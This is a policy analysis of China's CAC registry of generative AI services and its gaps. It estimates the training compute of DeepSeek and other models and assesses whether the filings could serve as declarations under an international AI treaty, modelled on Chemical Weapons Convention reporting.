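The public gets little information from the filings. DataGuidance's *China* reports that the CAC's first national list of generative AI services, released in April 2024, gave each model's name, the company that filed it, the territory and a number. The territory is the part of China where the company filed, which may not be where its servers are.

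In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 published records up to November 2025 and found that the names in them identify families of models rather than individual versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, both come under the name "DeepSeek". A few developers filed their updates separately in 2022 and 2023, but Qian reports that version updates now generally don't show up in the records. This supports the view that a filing belongs to a product and not to a particular version of its model.

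A company could complete every document that Pi and colleagues list for the generative AI filing, and describe its model's architecture accurately, without saying how big the model is. Their list therefore doesn't support the word "scale" in their claim that the filing captures the "scope, scale, and controllability" of the underlying models. A common measure of size is the parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a model. Officials often know this number anyway, because developers like to advertise it.

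Officials may be able to work out the volume of data indirectly. Under the national standard's reference methods, a company's machine check covers at least 10% of each type of training data. If the company reports both the share and the number of items it checked, simple division gives the total. This would be a count of documents or images, which is a poor substitute for the number of tokens, the short pieces of text in which developers measure training data. (The British register asks government departments for the quantity of their development data directly, and publishes the answer.)

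Companies used to report a little about their chips, under the supply-chain clause of TC260-003 that the final national standard dropped.

### A university form that covers chips

The best clue to the unpublished form is Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), an internal form on which staff and students register large-model projects. The project leader enters the number of training chips and their manufacturer, and says whether the project used an outside cloud platform. If it did, the leader also gives the provider's name, its type (foreign, private, state-owned or public institution) and the location of the servers, including the province if they are in China.

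For data, the leader enters the number of tokens of Chinese text, English text and code, the number of images, and the hours of video and audio, with the storage size of each in gigabytes. In a separate box, the leader must list every source of open-source data from abroad, such as Common Crawl or Wikipedia.

The university probably built this form around the CAC's rules. The form sorts training data into open-source, self-collected and commercial data, the same three groups as in CSET's translation of GB/T 45654-2025. It also has a field for the filing number of any existing model the project builds on. A university has little obvious reason to record who made the chips, so those questions may well come from the CAC's form too. In that case, the agency would already have chip counts for hundreds of models.

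This is a guess based on one university's paperwork, and other evidence suggests otherwise. The Guangzhou guide does not list computing power among the kinds of information companies should supply for a generative AI filing.

Even if the CAC asks the same questions as Peking University, it can't calculate training compute from the answers. One method uses the chips' combined speed and how long they ran, and the other uses the model's parameter count and the number of training tokens. The university's form asks for the number of chips and the number of tokens, but not the running time or the parameter count. Adding fields for those two figures would fill the gap.

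Staff can also use the form to register models that the CAC's filings don't cover, such as those still in development or those that only the developer's own researchers will use.

### Models and training runs outside the system

Qian names three areas the filings don't cover: companies' internal use of AI, non-public research such as military work, and operations abroad. There are at least two more gaps. A training run can take place long before any service exists, and a developer can publish a model without running a service.

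#### Internal use

Article 2 of the interim measures exempts a company that keeps a model for its own staff. This gap is small for a model that summarises meetings, but much larger when an AI developer uses its strongest model to write code and run experiments for months before releasing it, because the model may already be speeding up the company's next training run.

The records also omit services that a supplier builds for a single business customer. Qian gives the example of 01.AI, a start-up that began with consumer products but since early 2025 has mainly used DeepSeek's models to build workflows for companies. A firm can therefore appear in the registry for products that are no longer its main business.

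#### Training before a service exists

Companies don't have to tell the CAC that they plan to train a model or that they have started. Qian notes that developers must finish a model before they can submit it for review. The CAC therefore formally learns of a training run only after its first main stage is over. The public learns of it when the model is listed, which Qian estimates is typically two to five months after filing, with large variations between cases.

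The data show a lag before new applications and models are listed. New listings of applications that use existing models jumped about three months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and new listings of newly developed models jumped about six months after the release. Outsiders can use the lag to estimate the latest date by which a company must have finished a model, but they can't tell when the company began work on it.

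#### Published weights

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models. The interim measures regulate services for the public, and GB/T 45654-2025 defines a service provider as one that offers generative AI through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc." A file of weights on a download site is neither kind of interface, so on the most natural reading, a laboratory that publishes weights and runs no chatbot doesn't need the full review. Officials could still interpret the "etc." to include published weights, and the developer may have to file an algorithm as a technical supporter under the deep synthesis provisions.

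The duty then falls on whoever hosts the model for the Chinese public. If the host uses the unchanged weights of a filed model, local registration is probably enough, since the Guangzhou guide covers applications that call a filed model through an API "or in other ways". If nobody has filed the model, the host needs its own full filing and must answer questions about training data it has never seen. The CAC would learn who uses the model but not much about how its developer made it.

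#### Services sold only abroad

The interim measures also don't cover services that a Chinese company offers only to foreigners. The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on sale in the European Union wherever their developers are based, and it requires developers to document training compute, with an exemption for many open-source models. For some Chinese models, the European Commission could therefore be entitled to a compute figure that the CAC has never requested.

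#### Government and military use

State bodies file services that they offer to the public. Qian counts three models from China Mobile, five from China Telecom and seven from Inspur, an IT group, along with medical assistants at public hospitals and customer service tools at state-controlled banks. But when officials run models for their own work, there is no public service to file, and military models are outside the system altogether.

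The CAC addresses the government's own use of AI in separate guidelines, which it issued with the national planning commission in October 2025. CSET's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* is an English translation. The guidelines encourage central and local offices to use AI for paperwork, surveillance and forecasting events such as market swings and natural disasters. They urge lower-level offices to use the same systems as the offices above them, but don't specify how an office should choose a model.

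### DeepSeek in the registry

DeepSeek is a good test of the registry because the company has published so much about its models elsewhere. Its first entry appeared in the June 2024 batch, seven months before R1 made the company famous internationally. By November 2025 it had only two entries, far fewer than Tencent. China Daily reports that DeepSeek is also on the separate list of generative AI services.

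The June 2024 batch showed that a company called DeepSeek had an algorithm for public use. The entry was one of hundreds in the same form, and nothing in it indicated that DeepSeek was more important than the others. Counting each company's entries would have been even more misleading, because a laboratory with one excellent model files only one or two algorithms, far fewer than a company with many consumer products.

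A filing may also have little to do with the model that people later use. If Qian's estimate of the lag holds here, DeepSeek filed between January and April 2024, when its most capable general model was probably a 67-billion-parameter one from late 2023. It released V2 in May 2024, V3 in December and R1 in January 2025. The second entry may record one of these newer models, but a reader can't tell from the public record that the company had moved to far larger training runs.

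### How much compute DeepSeek-V3 took

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 contains everything needed for a good estimate of training compute. The usual rule of thumb is to multiply the parameter count by the number of training tokens and then by six, because each parameter takes part in about six operations per token. Roughly two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the prediction, and about four to work out how to correct the parameters.

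V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, because it consists of many specialised parts and sends each token through a few of them. Only the active parameters count towards the calculation. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A second set of figures gives a rough check. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million hours of computing on H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) attributes all of these hours to pre-training, but DeepSeek's total includes some later training. The hours come to about 10^10 chip-seconds, so each chip would have carried out about 3.3 × 10^14 useful operations per second. That is a third of the H800's top speed at 16-bit precision, which is normal for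 a large training run.

The check would detect a tenfold error but probably not a twofold one, because training runs vary that much in efficiency and DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic at a lower precision, at which the chip is faster. Both sets of figures also come from DeepSeek.

The same rule gives results for other Chinese models whose developers published the inputs:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of 10^25 FLOP |
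|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 67B (2023) | 67 billion | 2 trillion | 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V2 (2024) | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 33% |
| Kimi K2, from Moonshot (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 30% |

DeepSeek's training runs grew about fourfold from the first row to the third, but the registry shows no sign of this. The table covers only pre-training and leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers, as well as failed runs and experiments.

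Some companies publish a cost instead. Qian reports that MiniMax spent about US$535,000 renting computing resources to train its M1 model. This figure covers only the reinforcement learning that turned an existing model into M1. At two dollars per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed in its own report, it would pay for about 270,000 hours, a tenth of V3's total. That estimate leaves out the compute used to train the existing model.

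All of these estimates depend on what developers chose to publish. A company can withhold its token or parameter counts without breaking any filing rule, and outsiders then have to guess them. Commercial pressure can easily lead developers to publish less, particularly as companies stop releasing the weights of their best models.

### Compute thresholds in Europe and the United States

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold or of learning that it will. Companies usually plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice can be due before the run ends. The developer may argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold,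 and the Commission can also designate models below it.

The Act also requires many developers to keep technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request. This documentation includes the parameter count, training compute, training time and energy consumption, several of which are missing from the known Chinese forms. These provisions have applied since August 2025. Prabhakar and colleagues report that a 2026 regulation changed the schedule for several duties on high-risk systems. The regulation probably did not change the compute threshold.

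The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above US$500 million. These companies must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which the Chinese filings do not cover.

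President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI came closer to a declaration of training runs and facilities. It required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and computing clusters above a certain capacity, even if no one had yet trained a large model on them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was about a third of the current European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. With the same number of active parameters, DeepSeek would have needed about 45 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The estimate depends heavily on which parameters are counted. An official who mistakenly used all 671 billion would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP, far above the European threshold.

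No Chinese filing rule has a compute threshold. This makes sense because the system is mainly concerned with what the public reads, and a small model can produce forbidden content as readily as a large one. But without a threshold, the filing process gives the CAC no reason to find out which few of the 1,245 filed services use models from very large training runs.

### Other Chinese records of chips, data centres and electricity

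Chinese authorities know far more about computing power than the filings show, but the information is spread across many offices. The industry ministry and its local branches license commercial data centres. Customs officials record legal chip imports, but not smuggled chips or those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grid companies meter electricity, and planning authorities review the energy use of large construction projects.

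The CAC deals with chips outside the filing system. In July 2025 it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, a chip made for China. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the agency had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia product. The CAC presumably had some idea of which companies were ordering which chips, but nothing suggests that it learned this from filings.

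#### Subsidies

Shanghai's city government pays part of the cost when companies rent computing power for AI development. Under the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), companies can apply for vouchers for computing power, calls to other companies' models and training data. In some cases, their supplier can apply for them through a city platform that coordinates computing resources. The city should therefore have records of who rented how much computing power, and from whom.

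These records have a serious gap because the vouchers cover only capacity rented from suppliers with no corporate ties to the applicant. A developer can't claim vouchers for training on its own chips or its parent company's, and the largest developers are the most likely to have their own chips.

Other cities also collect figures on size. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan, about US$7 million, for foundation models trained on more than ten billion tokens, according to Qian. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 1,500 times that much text, so the rule may refer to ten billion parameters instead. Either way, a company has to show the city how large its model or dataset is before it gets the money.

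#### Electricity

To join Shanghai's list of recommended computing suppliers, a company must connect its local data centre to a municipal platform that tracks energy efficiency, under the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2025年度“模塑申城”工程服务商推荐目录申报工作的通知* (2025). The centre's cooling and other overheads may use at most a quarter as much electricity as its computers.

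Electricity records become much more useful as training runs get larger. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, and the chip-hours it reported imply a run of about 57 days. If each chip, with its share of the servers and network, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, a data centre at Shanghai's limit would need roughly 3.6 megawatts for the run. Many ordinary data centres use more than that, so the run would not stand out. A run of 10^26 FLOP on the same kind of chip over the same period would need about 62,000 chips and nearly 110 megawatts. A grid company would notice that load, but it couldn't tell from the meter whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions.

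#### Stock exchange disclosures

Investors may learn some things that the CAC's lists omit. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号* sets out how large-model companies without much revenue can list on the exchange's technology board. An applicant must argue publicly that it leads its field technically, and the measures it must address include "model scale and complexity" and its ranking in major evaluations over the past year. It would therefore have to disclose something about the size of its models, but the rule applies only to companies that want to sell shares there.

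#### Links to the filings

No published account of the filing system describes a link between these records and the CAC's. Officials could match records that share a company name, but a large technology group may file a model through one subsidiary, buy chips through a second and run its data centres through a third.

Local subsidy offices are the most likely place to find records linking a model's filing to its computing power. Qian reports that dozens of cities in the five provinces with the most filings pay companies 500,000 to five million yuan for each successful filing. Several local governments also offer computing vouchers. An official who handles both schemes could have a model's filing number and the bill for its computing power in one company file. Such records would be a by-product of industrial policy and would cover only companies that applied for the money.

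## Whether the filings could serve as treaty declarations

Nobody seems to have proposed in print that China use its CAC filings as declarations under an AI treaty. Any judgment about whether they could serve that purpose is therefore an inference from the Chinese rules, from how declarations work in older treaties, and from the considerable research on how states could check an AI agreement.

### How declarations work for chemicals

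The Chemical Weapons Convention mostly covers legal activity by private companies, as an AI treaty would. Makers of pesticides, medicines and plastics use some of the same chemicals as weapon makers, so states can't simply ban these chemicals. Instead, they declare who makes them, where and in what quantity, and international inspectors visit some of the sites.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies report to a national authority, which Article VII requires every member state to name. The state then sends a declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Because the state is responsible for the declaration, it needs the legal power to make companies report. The United States passed an implementation act in 1998, after it had ratified the convention, according to the notes in the draft AI treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature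 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

Article VI of the treaty, in the text that the OPCW publishes, gives each new member 30 days to make its initial declaration and requires further declarations every year. The treaty sorts the most sensitive chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 is for substances with almost no use except as weapons, such as sarin, and a country may hold at most one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. For these two schedules, the duties depend on the quantity at each site:

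| Chemical | The state must declare the site above | Inspectors may visit routinely above | Minimum notice of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg a year | 10 kg | 48 hours |
| Schedule 2, part A, others | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 48 hours |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |

States must also list plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of other organic chemicals, or more than 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine.

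The declaration thresholds for Schedule 2 chemicals are a tenth of the inspection thresholds, as British government guidance for companies explains (*Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025)). The OPCW therefore knows about a site well before it is large enough to inspect.

The thresholds apply to the amount a plant makes or uses, not the amount it sells, so a company that produces a Schedule 2 chemical and uses all of it itself still has to report it. States must declare planned as well as past activity. For Schedules 2 and 3, they must declare planned activity at least 60 days before the year begins, any later additions at least five days before the work starts, and past activity within 90 days of the end of the year.

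States also report their imports and exports of these chemicals by country, so the OPCW can compare the exporter's figure with the importer's without a site visit.

### How China collects its chemical declarations

China already has a reporting system for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The industry ministry runs it nationwide under the 2018 rules *《中华人民共和国监控化学品管理条例》实施细则*, and the CAC has no part in it. On 19 February 2025 the ministry issued trial rules for the yearly declarations, according to *National Controlled Chemicals Data Reporting and Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration Work Standards* (2025), a database entry by the chemicals consultancy CIRS.

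Under the Chinese text of those rules, *全国监控化学品数据申报和《禁止化学武器公约》宣布工作规范（试行）*, a national office for the convention sends a notice by 15 June for the next year's plans and another by 30 November for past activity. Each company has 35 working days from the notice to enter its figures in an online system. It must appoint an employee who knows some chemistry to do this, and its legal representative or a site representative checks the result.

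City officials review the figures and can visit the plant. Provincial officials compare them with the company's earlier figures, similar companies' figures, and the plant's construction and production permits. They have 50 working days from the notice to report to the national office, which submits the declaration to the OPCW through diplomatic channels. If the OPCW queries a figure or its inspectors find an error, the company has ten working days to correct it.

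Much of this resembles a CAC filing. In both, companies have online accounts, a named employee is responsible, and provincial officials check the papers before a national office does. The government's *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)* lists 1,425 industrial facilities that China declared in March 2015, slightly more than the 1,245 generative AI services now on file. Only 38 of those facilities were in the Schedule 2 group, and 1,211 were in the group for other organic chemicals.

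The biggest difference is that a provincial chemicals official can look up a plant's permit to see whether its declared output is plausible, while a CAC official has no public link from a model's filing to the chip and electricity records needed for a similar check.

### What an AI treaty would need to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the clearest account of what declarations would have to do in an AI treaty. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and separated the checking of declared uses of computing power from the search for undeclared ones. This gives inspectors four things to establish:

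- The developer really did the training or deployment that it declared.
- The declared models, data and code follow the rules.
- Known data centres have no large uses missing from the declarations.
- Nobody has a large set of AI chips that the declarations omit.

A state that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so even perfect tests of declared models would achieve little if it could hide a data centre.

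Baker and colleagues want declarations from organisations that own or use large amounts of AI computing power, meaning roughly thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Owners would declare their clusters, while users would declare far more, including model weights, training data and code, but through technology that lets a verifier run agreed tests without seeing the secrets. The owners' declarations are less sensitive because a rival gains much less from knowing where a data centre is than from having the model.

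Inspectors could look for undeclared uses of known chips by adding up the declared work and checking how much chip time is left over, a method called compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a data centre that keeps a register of its work and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

A data centre's register has to account for its computing fairly exactly. DeepSeek's figures for V3 imply about 3.3 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, so a data centre with 100,000 chips can do about 10^27 operations a year. If its register accounts for 90% of that, the other 10% is enough for a hidden training run of 10^26 FLOP. If the treaty limit were 10^25 FLOP, even a 1% gap would be too large, because it would be enough for a run of that size.

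Finding undeclared chips is harder. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Inspectors would count existing chips, starting from states' own reports, and install cameras to check that none left the building. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin this immediately if states let them in, whereas most technical alternatives need years of development.

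Declarations have a similar role in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, five include reports on how computing power is used, and four include official approval before training. In the scheme the paper derives from these proposals, most existing chips come under control when states declare them on joining, and inspectors and intelligence agencies look for the rest.

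The number of chips left to find could be large. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and another 1.12 million only to China as a whole. Epoch had located the buildings housing just 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large sites it could confirm from public sources.

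China, like some other governments, lacks independent checks on compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that companies report themselves. Some existing tools could help check compute, such as cloud companies' billing records and electricity meters. Meters on the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to come into wide use.

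Researchers are also working on checks for data centres that states have declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method in which a verifier records a digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator must later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The method doesn't address undeclared chips.

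### Five requirements for a declaration

The chemical treaty and the AI research suggest that a useful declaration needs the right content, full coverage, early timing, independent checking and a common format. The CAC system fully meets none of these five requirements, although some failures would be much easier to fix than others.

#### Right content

A treaty body would want to know how much compute a training run used, on which chips, and where. The known CAC forms cover none of this, but this is probably the easiest of the filings' shortcomings to fix.

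The agency could add the missing questions to its form, but it would also have to define how developers should calculate the answers. Under the industry ministry's rules, a company with 100 tonnes of a 60% solution reports 60 tonnes of the pure chemical, so all companies report on the same basis. Training compute needs a similar rule that specifies which parameters count and how to treat failed runs, reinforcement learning and any earlier model the developer built on.

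#### Full coverage

The filings' most serious weakness as treaty declarations is their coverage. Companies have to file only when a service reaches the public in mainland China, which excludes models that are used internally, offered only abroad or built for the military. A company can therefore follow every filing rule and never report a very large model.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, applies to relevant chemicals anywhere under a state's jurisdiction or control, and a plant must report what it consumes on site. China's own rules require companies to report a Schedule 2 chemical even if it is only an intermediate in making something else. An AI model that a developer uses only to help build its next model is a fairly close equivalent, but the CAC doesn't ask about such models.

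Chemical declarations are also territorial, which would be a problem for AI because a Chinese developer can rent chips in another country. The host state might then know about the data centre while China knew about the model. If both had to declare the training run, a treaty body could compare their declarations, much as the OPCW can compare import and export figures.

#### Early timing

The filings come too late, because the review starts only after the training that a treaty might want to limit.

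The OPCW receives a chemical company's plans for each year before that year begins. For a new small-scale Schedule 1 facility, the state must provide the location and a technical description at least 180 days before work starts. An AI treaty meant only to keep states informed could rely on later reports, but one that capped training runs would need reports before training, because a developer can copy and hide a trained model's weights far more easily than a chemical company can hide factory equipment.

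#### Independent checking

The CAC tests models, which many regulators don't do, but its tests wouldn't count as independent under a treaty. China would be what Baker and colleagues call the "prover", the party that has to show it is complying, so its own regulator couldn't also be the outside verifier, however careful its tests were.

The CAC's review also tests public AI products, which Baker and colleagues argue is not enough. They give three reasons, and all of them apply to the CAC. Such tests miss uses that are not public. A dishonest developer may recognise the testers and show them a better-behaved model. The model's answers also reveal little about how the developer trained it. The CAC is particularly vulnerable to the second problem because the company itself sets up the test accounts.

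The review still has some value for a treaty. If China agreed, international inspectors could use the same kind of accounts, which Chinese companies already know how to provide.

#### Common format

China's filings follow a national format that is uniform enough for officials to process hundreds a year, but other states could not use that format. The filings give product names, often without a model version, and foreign governments have no matching forms.

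The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) shows how much detail a common format needs. It provides forms, codes for countries and product types, production ranges, a file structure for electronic submissions and a date format. China's chemical rules also require companies to use a substance's official name instead of its brand name, and to keep the same code for each plant from year to year. For AI, each trained model would need its own lasting code, separate from that of any chatbot that uses it. The states would have to develop the format together, which would be tedious but not technically difficult.

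### An invented case

Suppose a Chinese firm trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 150 times as much as DeepSeek used for V3. Training starts on 1 January 2028 and takes 120 days. The firm then uses the model internally for four months and opens it to the public on 1 September.

If its chips ran at the same speed as those in DeepSeek's run, the firm would need about 146,000 of them, about an eighth of the number that Epoch could attribute only to China in general. Including cooling and other overheads, they would draw about 255 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, so a single site of this size would be hard to hide from other governments, though those governments might still not know what the chips were being used for.

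The table assumes that the treaty uses the chemical convention's deadlines and that the firm contacts its provincial CAC office on 1 June. The 1 June date is a guess because the review has no fixed length.

| Date | What happens | What the CAC learns from filings | What a treaty body would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2027 | 180 days remain before the data centre starts work | Nothing | The owner, the location and the number and type of chips |
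| 2 November 2027 | 60 days remain before the new year | Nothing | The plan for a run of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 January 2028 | Training starts | Nothing | Confirmation of the start, and access for inspectors |
| 24 January | The run passes 10^26 FLOP | Nothing | A running total that inspectors can check |
| 29 April | Training ends | Nothing | The final total and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities |
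| 1 May | Internal use begins | Nothing | What the firm uses the model for, and on how many chips |
| 1 June | The firm applies for the review | The model's existence, data sources and architecture, with test accounts to follow | Proof that this is the declared model |
| 1 September | The public gets access | The launch of a service already on file | Notice of the wider use and any new safeguards |

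The CAC would first hear of the model five months after training began. A treaty body using the chemical timetable would by then have known about the planned run for seven months and the data centre for almost eleven. Even on 1 June, the CAC might not learn the figure of 5 × 10^26.

The public would have to wait longer, because at the CAC's usual pace the model's name would probably not appear on the national list before late September.

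This is also the favourable case, because it assumes a new product. A firm that could afford 146,000 chips would almost certainly have filed a chatbot already. If the CAC treats a filing as belonging to the product, as its records suggest, the firm could run the old chatbot on the new model and might not face another review. The CAC would then learn about the change from a voluntary update, an inspection or the firm's advertising.

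Grid and planning officials would probably know about the site much earlier, but nothing in the filing rules would connect it to the model before June.

### Arguments for building on the filings

Supporters of a treaty could reasonably point to how much already exists: a legal duty to report, company accounts, named employees, provincial offices and practice in testing models before launch.

A new authority would need years to build this. The chemical system also suggests that China can turn local paperwork into a national declaration.

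If foreign inspectors found an illegal training run, domestic filings could also help establish whether the company had deceived its government or acted with official help. Baker and colleagues suggest that reporting duties could provide evidence on this. A government that discovered the violation and reported it promptly would look innocent, but it would look complicit if it had a working reporting system and stayed silent.

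### Arguments against

The main argument against using the filings as treaty declarations is that the requirement to file depends on whether a model is offered to the public, not on how powerful it is. A small public chatbot that writes poems has to go through the full review, while an internal model with a thousand times the compute does not. A treaty on powerful AI would need to cover the internal model and would have little need to cover the chatbot. Better enforcement of the present rules wouldn't help, because they don't require a filing for the internal model.

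Even a well-designed form will also fail to reveal a training run that a company or state wants to hide, because a developer willing to break an international limit will not report it. The risk of concealment is greater if the state is itself the violator, since it controls both the form and the officials who read it.

One reply is that declarations never do this alone. The OPCW also inspects declared sites, compares trade figures and, if another member requests a challenge inspection, can send inspectors to an undeclared site at short notice. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) models its proposal for AI on the OPCW, combining usage logs, audits of large data centres and challenge inspections. Declarations let inspectors concentrate on chips and buildings that nobody has explained. They also turn concealment into a false statement that other states can try to disprove.

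States sometimes declare very sensitive information. The notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* report that states have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities and have since verifiably destroyed most of them.

This answers the point about hidden runs well, but it doesn't fix the present filings. A declaration system has to get the relevant facts from honest companies before inspectors turn to dishonest ones, and the CAC's rules let an honest company leave out its most important model. The decisive problem is therefore what triggers a filing. China could keep the portal, the accounts and the provincial offices, but it would need a different duty to file.

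### Three possible designs

China could connect its filings to a treaty in at least three ways. The table applies each design to the invented firm.

| Design | When the firm would first report | Models covered | Legal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add compute fields to the present form | 1 June 2028 | Those that reach the mainland public | Small |
| Create a separate filing triggered by compute | 2 November 2027 | All above the threshold | Large |
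| Use present filings to cross-check data-centre declarations | 5 July 2027, through the data centre's declaration | Those that reach the public, plus all declared data centres | Large for data centres, small for the CAC |

#### Compute fields in the present form

The CAC could ask every company for its model's training compute, the number and type of chips used, the dates of the training run and the location of the data centre. Most companies would report modest numbers, and many could copy them from their own logs. The agency could do this without waiting for a treaty, and the answers would show for the first time which few filed services rely on very large training runs.

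To be useful, the form would also need a code for each model and a rule that any new training run above a certain size counts as a change to the filing.

The report would still arrive after training and would still omit internal models. This design suits an early agreement in which states only exchange information about public models, but it is far too weak for a limit on training.

#### A separate filing triggered by compute

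Under this design, the size of a planned run would determine whether a developer had to file, whatever it intended to do with the model. The duty would cover internal research, exports and published weights. Developers could file through the CAC's new portal, which already combines several kinds of filing.

The chemical treaty's double threshold would work well here. Developers might have to declare any run above 10^25 FLOP, while inspectors could make routine visits only for runs above 10^26. A run of 4 × 10^25 would then be declared but not routinely inspected, and if it grew unexpectedly, the authorities would already know about the developer. The data centre's owner should file separately from the developer, so that officials have two accounts of the same run.

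The thresholds would need regular revision because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. States first amended the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals in 2019, 22 years after it took effect, which would be much too slow for AI. But a lower threshold would cover more developers and smaller sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the threshold falls.

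This design would close most of the gap in coverage and timing, but it needs a new legal basis. The interim measures exempt anyone who doesn't serve the mainland public, so the CAC couldn't create the duty by adding a page to its form. The duty could go in the general AI law that the government has promised. Military runs would need a separate arrangement, since they are unlikely to be declared through a civilian portal.

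#### A cross-check on data-centre declarations

In the third design, the treaty would rely mainly on declarations of chips and data centres, and the CAC's filings would help check them. Every large model on the public list should match a training run declared at a data centre. If the invented firm launched a very capable model in September and no declared site could account for its training, other states would have good reason to ask questions.

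This check is appealing because the information comes from a different source. A company files with the CAC because it wants customers, and it can't easily sell a product to the public while hiding it from the regulator. Anyone cheating would therefore have to keep the model out of public use or falsify its training history.

The match would often be ambiguous. A developer may have trained the model abroad, started from another company's published weights, or used a larger model's answers to train a smaller one with less compute. Officials would need the compute fields and model codes of the first design to sort out these cases. The cross-check would also miss any model a developer kept for internal use.

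A serious limit on training would need the compute-triggered filing, declarations from data centres, and inspectors who could visit those data centres. The present filings would help check the declarations. Adding the compute fields is the obvious first step, because the CAC could do it now and the first year's answers would show how well Chinese companies can measure their own training runs.

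## Who could pass the information abroad, and on what terms

Under any of the three designs for linking the filings to a treaty, some Chinese body would have to send figures about Chinese companies out of the country. The CAC holds the filings, but it would be an awkward choice because it is also an office of the Communist Party.

### The CAC's two names

The CAC is also the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Party body for internet policy, which Xi Jinping chairs. The official phrase for this is "one institution, two nameplates". A 2018 State Council notice on government structure lists the CAC among the bodies directly under the Party's Central Committee. The CAC's head in 2024, Zhuang Rongwen, was also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department.

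The CAC can still deal with foreign governments. In June 2024 it signed a memorandum with Germany's digital ministry on data transfers between the two countries. But treaty inspectors would ask to see a company's original submission and to talk to the officials who checked it. Those officials may also handle papers for the Party commission, and a treaty between states gives inspectors no obvious right to see those. The State Secrets Law makes access harder, because it treats a Party secret as a state secret if a leak could harm national security or interests.

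The Party connection could also help a treaty. The commission coordinates internet policy across ministries, so it is much better placed than an ordinary regulator to make customs, energy and industry officials match their records on chips and electricity with the CAC's filings.

### Who would speak for China

Under China's 1990 law on concluding treaties, the State Council concludes them and the foreign ministry manages the process. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, must decide whether to ratify any treaty that differs from existing Chinese law, as a treaty on AI reporting very likely would.

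The foreign ministry would therefore normally negotiate the text and represent China at the new organisation, while another ministry collected the data. The industry ministry is the strongest candidate to collect it, because it already runs the chemical declarations and, unlike the CAC, licenses commercial data centres. The CAC could pass it the few facts about models that the treaty required, and foreign inspectors would then deal with an ordinary state ministry. This is an inference from the chemical precedent, as China has announced no such arrangement.

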